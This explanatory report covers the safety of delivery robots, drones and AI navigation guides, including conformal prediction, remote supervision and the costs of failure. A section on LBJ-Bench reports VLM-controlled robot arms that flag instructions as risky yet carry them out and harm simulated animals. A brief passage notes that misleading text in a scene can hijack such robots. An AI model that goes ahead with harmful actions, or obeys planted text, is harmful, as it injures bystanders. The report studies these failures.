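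A robot should ask for help at the curb, where waiting may delay it by no more than another signal cycle. It should start to cross only if it can finish or turn back without help. While it waits, it should keep clear of the curb ramp.

Many machines stopping at once can create a hazard, as robotaxis did in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of the city. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. At least three of them obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

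An AI guide can't physically stop its user, so its fallback is to stop giving advice. But silence at a curb could mean that the guide has found nothing to report, is still computing or has crashed. It is safer for the guide to announce, before the user steps off the curb, that it can't judge the crossing. The user can then rely on hearing, a cane or a guide dog, or call a remote human helper.

A phone that has crashed can't warn its user, so a guide could vibrate lightly every two seconds while it is working. The user would then notice when the pulses stop. If that happens halfway across a street, the user has to finish crossing without the guide, so its advice should never be their only reason for starting to cross.

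### How an agent can measure its own doubt

An agent can ask in time only if it has some measure of its own uncertainty. *CLASH* (2025), a paper on navigation agents, reviews the usual ones. The simplest is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible actions:

*H* = −Σ *p_i* × log *p_i*

With two options, crossing and waiting, *H* is highest when a model gives each a probability of 50 percent, and close to zero when it gives crossing 99 percent. But a model can give 99 percent to the wrong action, particularly in conditions unlike its training data.

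Developers can also train an extra output to estimate confidence, which requires retraining and labeled examples, or run the model several times and compare the answers, which multiplies the computation needed. Agreement between answers can mislead too, as the chair-counting test for AI guides showed.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80 percent of the decisions it makes with 80 percent confidence are correct. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CPNav* that developers train VLMs to predict text or match it to images, and that these models often assign substantial confidence to unsafe or pointless movements.

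### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works even with poorly calibrated confidence. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should consult a person. One of their examples is a robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. The method then works as follows:

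1. Collect *N* example situations in which people have labeled the right action.
2. Give each situation the score *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model almost ruled it out.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate *ε*, and sort the scores from low to high. The threshold *q* is the score in position *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
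4. In a new situation, keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If exactly one action remains, take it. Otherwise, ask a person.

With 19 examples and a tolerable error rate of 10 percent, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th score is 0.7. The robot then keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3:

| Model's probabilities at the curb | Actions kept | What the robot does |
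|---|---|---|
| Wait 0.90, cross 0.08, turn back 0.02 | Wait | Waits |
| Wait 0.55, cross 0.35, turn back 0.10 | Wait, cross | Asks |
| Wait 0.28, cross 0.27, turn back 0.25, go left 0.20 | None | Asks |

If the new situation is of the same kind as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the robot keeps the right action at least 90 percent of the time. With a worse model, the robot has to keep more actions and ask for help more often to reach the same 90 percent.

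Ren and colleagues found that their method needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the alternatives they tested. They promise task success on the assumption that the person always answers correctly.

Researchers disagree about what to do when no action passes the threshold. Ren and colleagues' robot asks for help, while Chen and colleagues' robot turns back and tries another route. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) test agents that take the model's highest-ranked action anyway. That seems a poor rule for a street, since the model's confidence in that action is below the threshold.

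### From one decision to a whole route

A 90 percent guarantee for each decision falls to 35 percent over ten independent decisions (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Decisions on the same route also affect one another, so the counting argument no longer holds. Ren and colleagues therefore score each multi-step task by its worst decision, and Feliren and colleagues do the same for routes of varying length.

With the stronger guarantee, the agent asks for help more often. Feliren and colleagues tested DUET, an older indoor navigation model, with a tolerable error rate of 30 percent. When they calibrated on single decisions, the agent kept an average of one action and would hardly ever have asked for help, but the kept actions included the right one only 61 percent of the time, not the intended 70. Calibrating on whole routes raised this to 90 percent, with an average of 5.2 actions kept.

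They then let DUET ask for help whenever it kept more than a set number of actions:

| When the agent asks | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions remain | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions remain | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action remains | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The helper in this test was the simulator, which had the full map and always gave the right action. A person looking at one camera view would make mistakes and take longer. An agent that asks on a third of its decisions also keeps its helper busy for much of the trip.

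Chen and colleagues accepted a looser guarantee for a small indoor robot. They set the tolerable error rate at 45 percent, so the method was guaranteed to keep a successful route open in only 55 percent of searches. Even so, the robot's success rate in 24 real runs was about a quarter higher than without calibration.

### Why a changing street can break the guarantee

The counting argument requires the examples and the new situations to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the odds. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, describe this condition as hard to verify and often violated in practice.

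A change in the mix of situations is enough to violate it. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the method keeps the right answer too seldom if hard cases become more common after calibration. Suppose a robot keeps the right action at 94 percent of daytime crossings and 54 percent of night crossings:

- If one crossing in ten is at night, the average is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90 percent.
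- If half are at night, as they might be in winter, the average is 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 54 = 74 percent.

The robot and its software are the same in both cases. Even in the first case, the 90 percent average would hide the poor performance at night.

The machine can change as well. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, lists worn hardware and drifting sensors among the reasons such guarantees do not strictly hold in use. Feliren and colleagues found that the route-level guarantee held when the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, but in unfamiliar buildings only one of six combinations of model and dataset reached its target.

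An operator could calibrate separately for day and night crossings and recalibrate in each new city, but strict targets need a lot of data. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the method needs at least 999 labeled examples. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, so the robot rules out no action and always asks for help. At Starship's average of 20 crossings per delivery, one error in 1,000 crossings would still be about one error every 50 deliveries.

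The method gives little protection when the model is confidently wrong, because usually only one action then remains and the robot therefore doesn't ask for help. The rule of treating a doubtful signal as red has the same weakness.

### Recognizing a danger and going ahead anyway

Doubt about how to carry out an instruction is different from doubt about whether to carry it out. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, studied the second kind with a simulated robot arm on a household tabletop. Their benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 scenes in which the only safe response is to refuse because following the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave door while a cat is in the way.

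The researchers tested twelve VLMs in two ways. In one, the model looked at the scene and judged whether the instruction was risky. In the other, it controlled the arm. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
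| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

(In the remaining runs, the model neither caused harm nor refused because of the danger, usually because it failed at the task.)

Ten of the twelve models classified more than 87 percent of the instructions as risky, but only two refused in more than 70 percent of runs. In about half of the harmful runs, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the danger. In another 16 percent, the model identified a danger and tried to avoid it but still caused harm. For example, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of a cat but hit it with a door.

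Across all twelve models, harm was most common when only the image revealed the danger, occurring in 50 percent of runs, compared with 25 percent when the original instruction stated the danger. Most street instructions resemble the first case, since "continue to the pharmacy" gives no warning of an open manhole on the way.

Having the models write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut harm from 37 to 30 percent. When the models refused, 88 percent of the time they did so before the arm moved. A delivery robot often meets a hazard after it has set off, so if it refuses to continue, it must also find somewhere safe to wait.

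These results suggest having a separate check that judges risk and can veto a maneuver, much as the VLN-SAFE guard vetoes steps into obstacles. But Chang and colleagues asked for risk judgments only on the hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 percent. The study therefore doesn't show how often such a check would stop a robot unnecessarily.

*Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, from UC Santa Cruz, reports that misleading text in a scene can also redirect agents like these. Filtering out all text would fail because the agents need to read street signs.

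### What a remote supervisor sees and controls

In early 2026, seven companies that develop driverless cars or trucks answered US Senator Edward Markey's questions about remote help. Their letters concern road vehicles but include details that are scarce for sidewalk fleets.

A supervisor at Zoox, a robotaxi company, receives the vehicle's sensor data and planned movement. Motional's supervisors have access to the outside cameras and sensors but can't see the cabin. Sometimes the supervisor only has to approve the vehicle's plan for getting around an obstacle. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent, because its cars have become better at changing lanes.

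At most of these companies, the supervisor never takes control. At Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, staff can only give information or advice, and the truck's software follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a stopped car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles per hour, but as of February had never used it outside training.

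Delay matters less for advice than for direct control. Waymo's letter gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. At 250 milliseconds each way, a remote driver's command would arrive half a second after the image it was based on, even if the driver reacted instantly, so a sidewalk robot would have to drive well below its top speed.

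Sidewalk companies have published less. Starship Technologies lists "remote monitoring & piloting of our robots" among the main functions of its operations teams, which suggests that people can drive the robots remotely. An executive quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Starship* compares the supervisors' panel to air traffic control for a thousand robots, where a supervisor can select and watch any robot. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries* repeats the company's claim that the robots cross roads "without active human supervision". These accounts are compatible if supervisors can watch any robot but don't normally watch each crossing.

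The amount of work left for human supervisors depends on how often the robots need help. If the fleet makes 125,000 crossings a day, one minute of help at every thousandth crossing would take about two hours of work a day. At every tenth crossing, it would take 208 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Serve does not disclose how often its robots need remote assistance or how many robots each supervisor oversees, according to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*.

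Waymo's supervisors don't watch cars continuously either. The car sends a request, and an available person answers within seconds, then moves on to another car. The car has usually resolved the question before the answer arrives. This arrangement lets a few people support many machines, but it can't catch an error if the machine doesn't detect a problem and so sends no request.

### When the connection drops

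A vehicle that loses its connection has to reach a safe state without help. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the freeway if nobody answers, and Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over. If Motional can't resolve a problem remotely, it may send staff to the vehicle.

A sidewalk robot could similarly leave the road and wait where it doesn't block the path, but only if the necessary software runs on the robot. WayTrace's robot, which relies on a remote server, stays where it is when commands stop arriving. That is reasonable on a sidewalk but dangerous on a crosswalk. A robot could reduce the risk by checking its connection at the curb and waiting there if the signal is weak.

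### How many supervisors does a fleet need?

The average number of busy supervisors depends on three quantities:

busy supervisors = robots × minutes per request / minutes between requests

If each of 100 robots needs one minute of help every 30 minutes, that is 100 × 1/30 ≈ 3.3 people. Four could handle the work on average, but requests come in clumps. If they arrive at random and vary in length around an average of one minute, a standard queueing formula called Erlang C gives these waits:

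| Supervisors on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 59 seconds |
| 5 | 33% | 12 seconds |
| 6 | 15% | 3 seconds |

Adding a fifth supervisor cuts the average wait by about 80 percent, although the five are idle a third of the time. An operator that staffs only for the average workload saves money, but its robots spend longer stopped in the street waiting for help.

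Now suppose a fault stops 20 robots at once and each needs one minute of help. If all five supervisors are free, they answer five robots immediately, five after one minute, five after two and the last five after three. The average wait is 1.5 minutes instead of 12 seconds. If one of the last five had stopped in the traffic lane described earlier, it would meet nine vehicles.

The other 80 robots keep sending about 2.7 requests a minute, so the five supervisors can reduce the backlog by about 2.3 requests a minute and clear it in almost nine minutes (20/2.3 ≈ 8.7). If each stopped robot needs five minutes of help instead of one, the backlog is 100 minutes of work and takes about 43 minutes to clear.

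A lasting fault is worse because the robots soon need help again. If all 100 robots need a minute of help every five minutes, the work requires 20 people. With only five people, the queue grows until most of the robots are standing still.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. On the Saturday of the San Francisco blackout, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a surge in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

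At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for its fleet, according to SFCTA. In its letter to the senator, Waymo also treated the ratio of staff to cars as confidential, but it gave enough figures for a rough estimate. About 70 people were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. With the same staffing during the blackout, each person would have had about 21 stalled cars to handle.

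Some of the cars were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, points out that staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

An operator can prepare for such faults by limiting how many machines are out when supervisors are busy. Zoox monitors its supervisors' workload in real time and can bring in more staff or make fewer robotaxis available. A sidewalk fleet could hold its robots at their stations or at the nearest safe curb. Supervisors could also give one answer to every robot with the same problem. This would clear the queue quickly, but a wrong answer would affect the whole group, much as one deployment error sent several robots onto the same Chicago sidewalk.

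## What does a failure cost, and who bears it?

When a delivery goes wrong, the operator usually refunds the customer, repairs the machine and pays someone to fetch it. The failure can also harm people who never ordered anything, such as the bus passengers hurt in Tallinn.

| Kind of cost | What the operator may pay | What people who never chose the service may bear |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Compensation, if the injured person makes a successful claim | Pain, lost work and medical bills that nobody reimburses |
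| Property damage | Repairs to its own machine, and to other property if it accepts a claim | Damage without a settled claim, and the time it takes to make one |
| Blocked passage | Usually nothing, though some cities charge penalties | A detour, a step into the road or an abandoned trip |
| Delay to others | Usually nothing | Lost time |
| Lost goods | A refund to the customer | Usually nothing |
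| Recovery of the machine | Staff and transport | Help from passersby, police or a utility company |

Companies can need outsiders' help to recover their machines. Streetsblog California (2022) described city pilots in which people had to set fallen robots upright and drivers hit some of the robots. Amazon needed the local utility's help to remove its drone in Michigan. Serve Robotics' *Safety & Privacy* describes a plan with instructions for police, fire and ambulance services on managing the company's robots in an emergency. The plan may save time, but public employees still have to manage the robots.

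Delays to pedestrians are harder to count. *Robots Among Us*, an observational study in San José, found that pedestrians are unsure how a delivery robot will move next because it offers no eye contact or body language. If each delivery delayed 20 people by three seconds, the total would be one minute per delivery, or about 42,000 hours across the 2.5 million deliveries Starship made in 2025.

### How much energy is in an impact?

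A moving robot has kinetic energy, and a hovering drone has energy because of its height:

robot: *E* = ½ × *m* × *v*²

drone: *E* = *m* × *g* × *h*

Here *m* is mass in kilograms, *v* is speed in meters per second, *g* is 9.81 and *h* is height in meters. The result is in joules.

*CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the manufacturers' figures for two sidewalk robots. Amazon's MK30 drone weighs about 78 pounds empty, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026). Wing's lighter Hummingbird has a maximum takeoff weight of about 15 pounds (FAA, 2024) and delivers from a height of 23 feet, according to AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston*.

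| Machine | Mass | Speed or height | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship robot, walking speed | 35 kg | 1.4 m/s | 34 J |
| Segway E1 robot, walking speed | 50 kg | 1.4 m/s | 49 J |
| Segway E1 robot, top speed | 50 kg | 3.6 m/s | 316 J |
| Wing Hummingbird, delivery height | 6.8 kg | 7.0 m | 470 J |
| Amazon MK30 after dropping its package | 35.4 kg | 4.0 m | 1,400 J |

The Starship robot and the MK30 drone have almost the same mass, but a falling MK30 would hit the ground with about 40 times the robot's energy. If it fell fully loaded from 180 feet, near the bottom of its cruising altitude range, it would have about 20,000 joules, minus losses to air resistance.

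A drone can be heavy even if its cargo is light. According to DroneXL, a drone news site, the MK30 weighs 15.6 pounds for each pound of cargo it can carry, compared with 6.9 for Zipline's P2 and about 5 for one of Wing's drones.

For robots, speed matters more than mass because kinetic energy increases with the square of speed. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that the Coco 2 can travel at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and in bike lanes. At that speed, it has about 17 times as much kinetic energy as at walking pace.

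### Why the same energy can cause different injuries

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a mobility robot into an adult dummy and a dummy of a three-to-five-year-old child. With a dummy rider, the robot weighed 133 kilograms. At 3.1 meters per second it had about 640 joules, but the estimated risk depended on whom it hit and where:

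- **Child's chest:** 51 percent risk of serious injury
- **Child's head:** 14 percent risk of serious injury
- **Adult's lower leg:** 33 percent risk of a broken tibia

Without the rider, the robot weighed 60 kilograms and had less than half as much energy, yet the risk to the child's chest was still 32 percent. Part of the reason is that most of a heavy robot's energy stays in its forward motion. If the person is standing still, the energy available to deform the robot and the person's body is at most:

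*E* = ½ × (*m*_robot × *m*_person)/(*m*_robot + *m*_person) × *v*²

For the 15-kilogram child, that comes to 58 joules with the lighter robot and 65 with the heavier one. Paez-Granados and Billard similarly found, in a computer model of head injuries, that a robot's mass makes little difference above 20 kilograms. The surface matters much more, and a rubber cover reduced the model's head-injury score by up to 93 percent.

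At 1.0 and 1.5 meters per second, the tests showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest. But the adult's risk of a broken tibia was 8 percent at the lower speed and 15 percent at the higher. Older people would face a higher risk, nearly twice as high for women over 70.

Falling after a collision can do more harm than the robot's impact. An 81.5-kilogram adult whose center of mass drops one meter releases about 800 joules, over 20 times the energy of a Starship robot at walking speed. From tests with dummies, Paez-Granados and Billard estimated that hitting the ground could seriously injure the head in 70 percent of falls after slow impacts and 66 percent after fast ones. But dummies can't catch themselves, so the tests don't measure how often a real person would fall.

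### How CostNav prices a collision

CostNav is a benchmark that converts simulated failures into dollars. Kim and colleagues simulated a Segway E1 delivering popcorn on a 200-by-200-meter map of city sidewalks with pedestrians, construction sites and street furniture. They tested seven navigation methods, with 100 runs each. The score is the margin per run:

margin = $3.49 × share of deliveries on time and intact − operating costs

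The $3.49 is the delivery fee for a robot service on a university campus. The largest operating cost is usually pedestrian injury. For each contact, the simulator records Δ*v*, the change in speed, and the benchmark calculates:

injury cost = (50/4,536) × Σ *P_i*(Δ*v*) × price_*i*

*P_i* is the probability of an injury of severity *i*, taken from a curve for car crashes. The prices come from US road-safety estimates and include medical care, lost work and legal fees, but not pain. They are $380 for no injury, $8,487 for a minor one, $60,464 for a moderate one and $261,200 for a serious one. The fraction scales the result down from a 4,536-kilogram vehicle to a 50-kilogram robot.

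Repair costs depend on how often a robot tips over or takes such hard knocks that a person has to recover it:

repair cost = ($8,000/18,250) × 0.15 × (rescue rate/0.002)

The robot costs $8,000 and makes 18,250 deliveries in its two-year life, and yearly maintenance is about 15 percent of its price. In real-world use, one in 500 deliveries (0.2 percent) needs a rescue, according to a Serve filing. A method that needs rescue in 20 percent of runs therefore has 100 times the normal repair cost, or $6.58 per run.

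All seven methods lost money. The last two columns show what happens if the injury cost is half as large or zero:

| Method | On time and intact | Needed rescue | Injury cost | Margin | Margin, half injury cost | Margin, no injury cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANVAS | 70% | 20% | $14.38 | −$28.40 | −$21.21 | −$14.02 |
| Nav2 with GPS | 46% | 22% | $20.58 | −$37.34 | −$27.05 | −$16.76 |
| Nav2 with AMCL | 43% | 33% | $29.32 | −$44.07 | −$29.41 | −$14.75 |
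| ViNT | 10% | 36% | $29.89 | −$50.52 | −$35.57 | −$20.63 |
| NoMaD | 1% | 21% | $9.76 | −$32.08 | −$27.20 | −$22.32 |
| GNM | 0% | 16% | $11.64 | −$24.04 | −$18.22 | −$12.40 |
| NavDP | 0% | 9% | $9.30 | −$15.75 | −$11.10 | −$6.45 |

The two Nav2 versions use conventional planning software with lidar, and AMCL also matches the lidar scan to a map. The other five are learned policies. Kim and colleagues don't link any of the seven to a commercial fleet, so these losses are not estimates of what Starship or Serve loses.

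CANVAS, which steers using a color camera and GPS, was the most successful. It earned an average of $2.44 per run and cost $30.85. Besides injuries and repairs, that cost included $6.00 for property damage and $3.89 for refunds. The property damage figure is sensitive to chance because it came from two contacts with building glass in 100 runs, at $300 each. One contact more or fewer would change it by $3.00.

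### Do the prices hold up?

The injury curve is the weakest part of the model. *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V* (Wang, 2022) fitted it to data on people inside passenger vehicles, in crashes where at least one vehicle had to be towed. Wang's curve for all crashes gives a 19 percent chance of minor injury at zero change in speed. With CostNav's prices, the lightest contact would cost about $27, or nearly eight delivery fees.

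The curve probably underestimates the risk of a fast impact with a child. At 7 miles per hour, it gives a 0.3 percent chance of serious or worse injury. In the crash tests at about that speed, the child's risk of chest injury was 32 to 51 percent. Wang warns that the curves may not apply to crashes very different from those in the sample.

The scaling by mass is also doubtful. The 4,536 kilograms is the upper weight limit for a passenger vehicle, not a typical weight, and using a 2,000-kilogram car instead would more than double every injury cost. The crash tests suggest that harm doesn't rise in proportion to a robot's mass.

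CANVAS still loses $21.21 per run if the injury cost is halved, whether because there are half as many contacts or because injured people bear half the cost themselves. The ranking is less stable, since CANVAS's lead over Nav2 with AMCL shrinks from almost $16 in the original results to 73 cents if injuries cost nothing.

NavDP loses the least money because it barely moves. It traveled 11 meters on average and ran out of time in 91 percent of runs. By the same formulas, a robot that never left its station and touched nobody would lose only the $3.49 refund, less than any of the seven methods. The margin is therefore useful only alongside the share of deliveries completed.

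CANVAS needed rescue 100 times as often as the robots in Serve's filing, although those robots had remote supervisors to help them. At Serve's rate, the repair cost would fall from $6.58 to about 7 cents. CANVAS's simulated runs averaged only 90 meters, but each could earn the fee for a full delivery. Starship's robots average 2.2 kilometers per delivery, so at the same contact rate per meter, injuries would cost about 24 times as much.

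The margin also leaves out supervisors' wages, although Kim and colleagues list the figures needed to estimate them. If one person earning $24 an hour watches four robots and a delivery takes 22 minutes, supervision costs:

$24 × (22/60) / 4 = $2.20

That is almost two-thirds of the delivery fee, even if nothing goes wrong.

### The check on a real robot

The researchers then ran CANVAS on a real Segway E1 along a city sidewalk. The robot completed five of eight deliveries on time and intact, or 62.5 percent, close to the 70 percent in simulation. It hit a fence once and plants twice, and one of the plant collisions spilled the popcorn. In two of the three collisions, a safety operator stopped the robot, and the researchers estimated how hard it would otherwise have hit.

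The margin was −$19.65 per run. The robot touched none of the pedestrians present in the real trial, so the cost of contact with pedestrians, the largest cost in the simulation, was zero. Kim and colleagues take the similar success rates in the simulation and the trial as evidence that the simulation's results apply to real streets. But with only eight runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 91 percent.

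The trial supports the conclusion that these methods would lose money, since the cost of refunds, repairs and damage to plants and fences far exceeded the fee even without any injuries. It can't show whether the simulated injury cost is realistic.

### What benefits are there to set against the costs?

Promoters of sidewalk robots and drones claim benefits, but these claims are not measurements. Sidewalk-robot companies say they offer an alternative to expensive, polluting vehicles, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* In DroneLife (2025), Adrian Doko, who heads a local chapter of a drone industry group, claims that drones reduce traffic and emissions and speed up access to essential goods.

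There is some evidence that a sidewalk robot uses little energy. The real Segway drew 138 watts in a ten-minute drive. At the 0.94 meters per second it averaged in the delivery trial, Starship's average of 2.2 kilometers would take about 0.09 kilowatt-hours, or 2 to 3 cents of electricity. The saving depends on what the robot replaces:

energy saved per delivery = *s* × *E*_car − *E*_robot

Here *s* is the share of deliveries that replace a car trip. If a car trip uses ten times as much energy as a robot delivery, the service saves energy only if more than one in ten deliveries replaces a car trip. A delivery that replaces a walk to the café increases energy use.

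Replacing a van trip is harder because a van carries many parcels on one round. The couple in Michigan had expected a truck to bring their shampoo, and the truck probably still made its other deliveries nearby.

The FAA's assessment of Amazon's Detroit service doesn't settle the question, since it gives consumer demand as the reason for the service and doesn't analyze air quality or climate in detail. The FAA estimates that up to 500 deliveries a day could pass over a single location, which, counting return flights, is about one drone a minute between 6 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. It found that the noise would not be significant, but residents would hear the drones whether or not they ordered anything.

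Lower prices are another possible benefit. Scientific American cites a 2018 McKinsey forecast that self-driving vehicles and sidewalk robots could cut the cost of the last stage of delivery by up to 40 percent. Based on the supervision estimate above, the saving appears to depend heavily on how many robots one person can watch.

A delivery could matter much more to someone who can't travel than to a customer who saves a few minutes. Amazon delivers packages of up to five pounds by drone, typically within an hour, which could help someone who urgently needs a small item. But its most popular drone item was AA batteries, and that doesn't show how many buyers had trouble leaving home. According to the Serve filing, customers meet the sidewalk robot at the curb and unlock it themselves, which may be impossible for someone who can't get down the stairs.

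The best-documented benefits to pedestrians are small and local. Los Angeles used Coco's route data to help choose where to add three curb ramps in Venice, according to Next City. Coco's robots also report obstacles such as badly parked scooters to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind and low-vision people. Robot.com, another operator, collected about 35,000 data points on sidewalk conditions in a year. But apart from the ramps in Venice, cities don't appear to have used such data for repairs.

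Cities can also charge operators for some of the costs that other people bear. Since January 2026, West Hollywood has put robot fees, fines and a share of advertising revenue into a fund for accessibility improvements, which it expects to raise $40,000 to $80,000 a year. The advertising share is $4 per robot per day, or 16 cents per delivery at CostNav's assumed 25 deliveries a day. In Philadelphia, a council member proposed a $1,000 surcharge on robot deliveries, which an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argues would drive the robots out. A fee tied to blocked ramps or rescues would give operators a more direct reason to prevent them, but a city would first need reliable counts of both.

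## How much evidence would show that a deployed system is safe?

To show that a delivery robot causes serious harm on fewer than one trip in a million, an operator needs about three million trips without serious harm. Those trips must use much the same software and streets as future trips, and someone has to count the harm reliably. Starship's robots have made more than three million trips, but the company publishes its trip totals without a count of injuries.

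### Why a count needs a denominator

By December 8, 2025, a petition to pause delivery robots in Chicago had gathered over 350 incident reports from residents, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Josh Robertson, who started the petition, later put the number at about 850. Either number could describe a dangerous fleet or a fairly safe one, depending on the exposure, which is the amount of operation behind the count:

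rate = incidents / exposure

The 350 incidents would amount to one in every 100 deliveries if the robots had made 35,000 deliveries, but one in every 10,000 if they had made 3.5 million.

The best unit of exposure depends on the risk:

| Risk | Unit of exposure |
|---|---|
| A vehicle hits a sidewalk robot | Road crossings |
| A robot hits a pedestrian | Miles of sidewalk, or better, people passed |
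| A robot blocks the way | Hours on the street, including time spent parked |
| A drone hits a cable over a yard | Deliveries |
| A drone's motor fails while cruising | Flight hours |
| An AI guide sends someone into danger | Instructions followed |

Measuring collisions in the wrong unit can hide a large difference in risk. Suppose vehicles hit the robots in two fleets equally often, twice per million miles, but the first fleet makes ten crossings per mile and the second makes two. The first fleet then has 0.2 collisions per million crossings and the second has 1, so each crossing is five times as risky in the second fleet.

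The best unit of evidence for AI guides is the hardest to count, because a company's server can record its model's instruction to turn left, but not whether the person turned or what happened next.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has a probability *p* of causing a serious incident on each trip, independently of other trips. The chance of *N* trips without one is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

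1. (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05
2. *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*

The upper bound on the incident rate is one per 1,000 trips after 3,000 trips without an incident, and one per million after three million. The true rate may be far lower, but the incident-free record can't show that.

A single incident does not ruin a record, but it raises the bound by more than half:

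| Serious incidents | Upper bound on the rate | Trips needed to show a rate below one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*N* | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*N* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*N* | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*N* | 7.8 million |

At 125,000 crossings a day, Starship's fleet makes three million crossings in 24 days, but at its 2025 pace it would need more than a year to make three million deliveries. A smaller operation would take too long for the evidence to be useful. Ohio State University's 125 Avride delivery robots typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). At that rate, three million deliveries would take 2,000 days.

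The formula also assumes that incidents are independent. The two Amazon drones that hit the same crane in Arizona did not crash independently, since the crane endangered every flight on the route. When incidents cluster like this, a clean record is weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because the fleet may not yet have encountered a similar hazard.

### What a software update does to the record

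The bound applies to the system that made the trips. If an operator replaces the model that reads traffic signals, the old trips are only indirect evidence about the new one. A simple way to express this is to give the old trips a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

effective trips = new trips + *w* × old trips

Suppose a fleet has a clean record of 10 million trips before an update and 100,000 since:

- With *w* = 1, the bound is one incident per 3.4 million trips.
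- With *w* = 0.1, it is one per 370,000.
- With *w* = 0, it is one per 33,000.

The weight is a judgment that an operator would need to defend. For signal reading, it may be near 1 after a new battery monitor is installed but near zero after a new perception model is. Updates can also make a machine less safe. In Oregon, an Amazon update made its drones' landing sensors more prone to false readings in rain.

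Safety evidence from one place also counts for less in another, so Starship Technologies' campus deliveries are weak evidence about the safety of its grocery deliveries in cities.

Safety may be hardest to show for AI guides, because a provider can change the model on its server without the user noticing. Zhang and colleagues treat any claim about smart glasses as conditional on the system version, hardware and operating environment, among other things. By that standard, a trial of an AI guide from last year may not support any claim about the version in use today.

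### What the operators' figures can support

Few operators publish both the number of incidents and the number of miles or trips over which they occurred. The following calculations use Serve Robotics' quarterly results, Axios' report on Ohio State, and a statement by Coco in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). For comparison, they include a claim about Tesla's driverless taxis from *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026).

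| Fleet | Exposure | Incidents stated | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avride at Ohio State, 2025–26 | Nearly 235,000 deliveries | None given | 1 per 78,000 deliveries, if there were no incidents |
| Serve, second quarter of 2026 | About 893,000 robot-hours | None given | 1 per 298,000 hours, if there were no incidents |
| Coco | Over 1 million miles | One "of this kind" | 1 per 211,000 miles |
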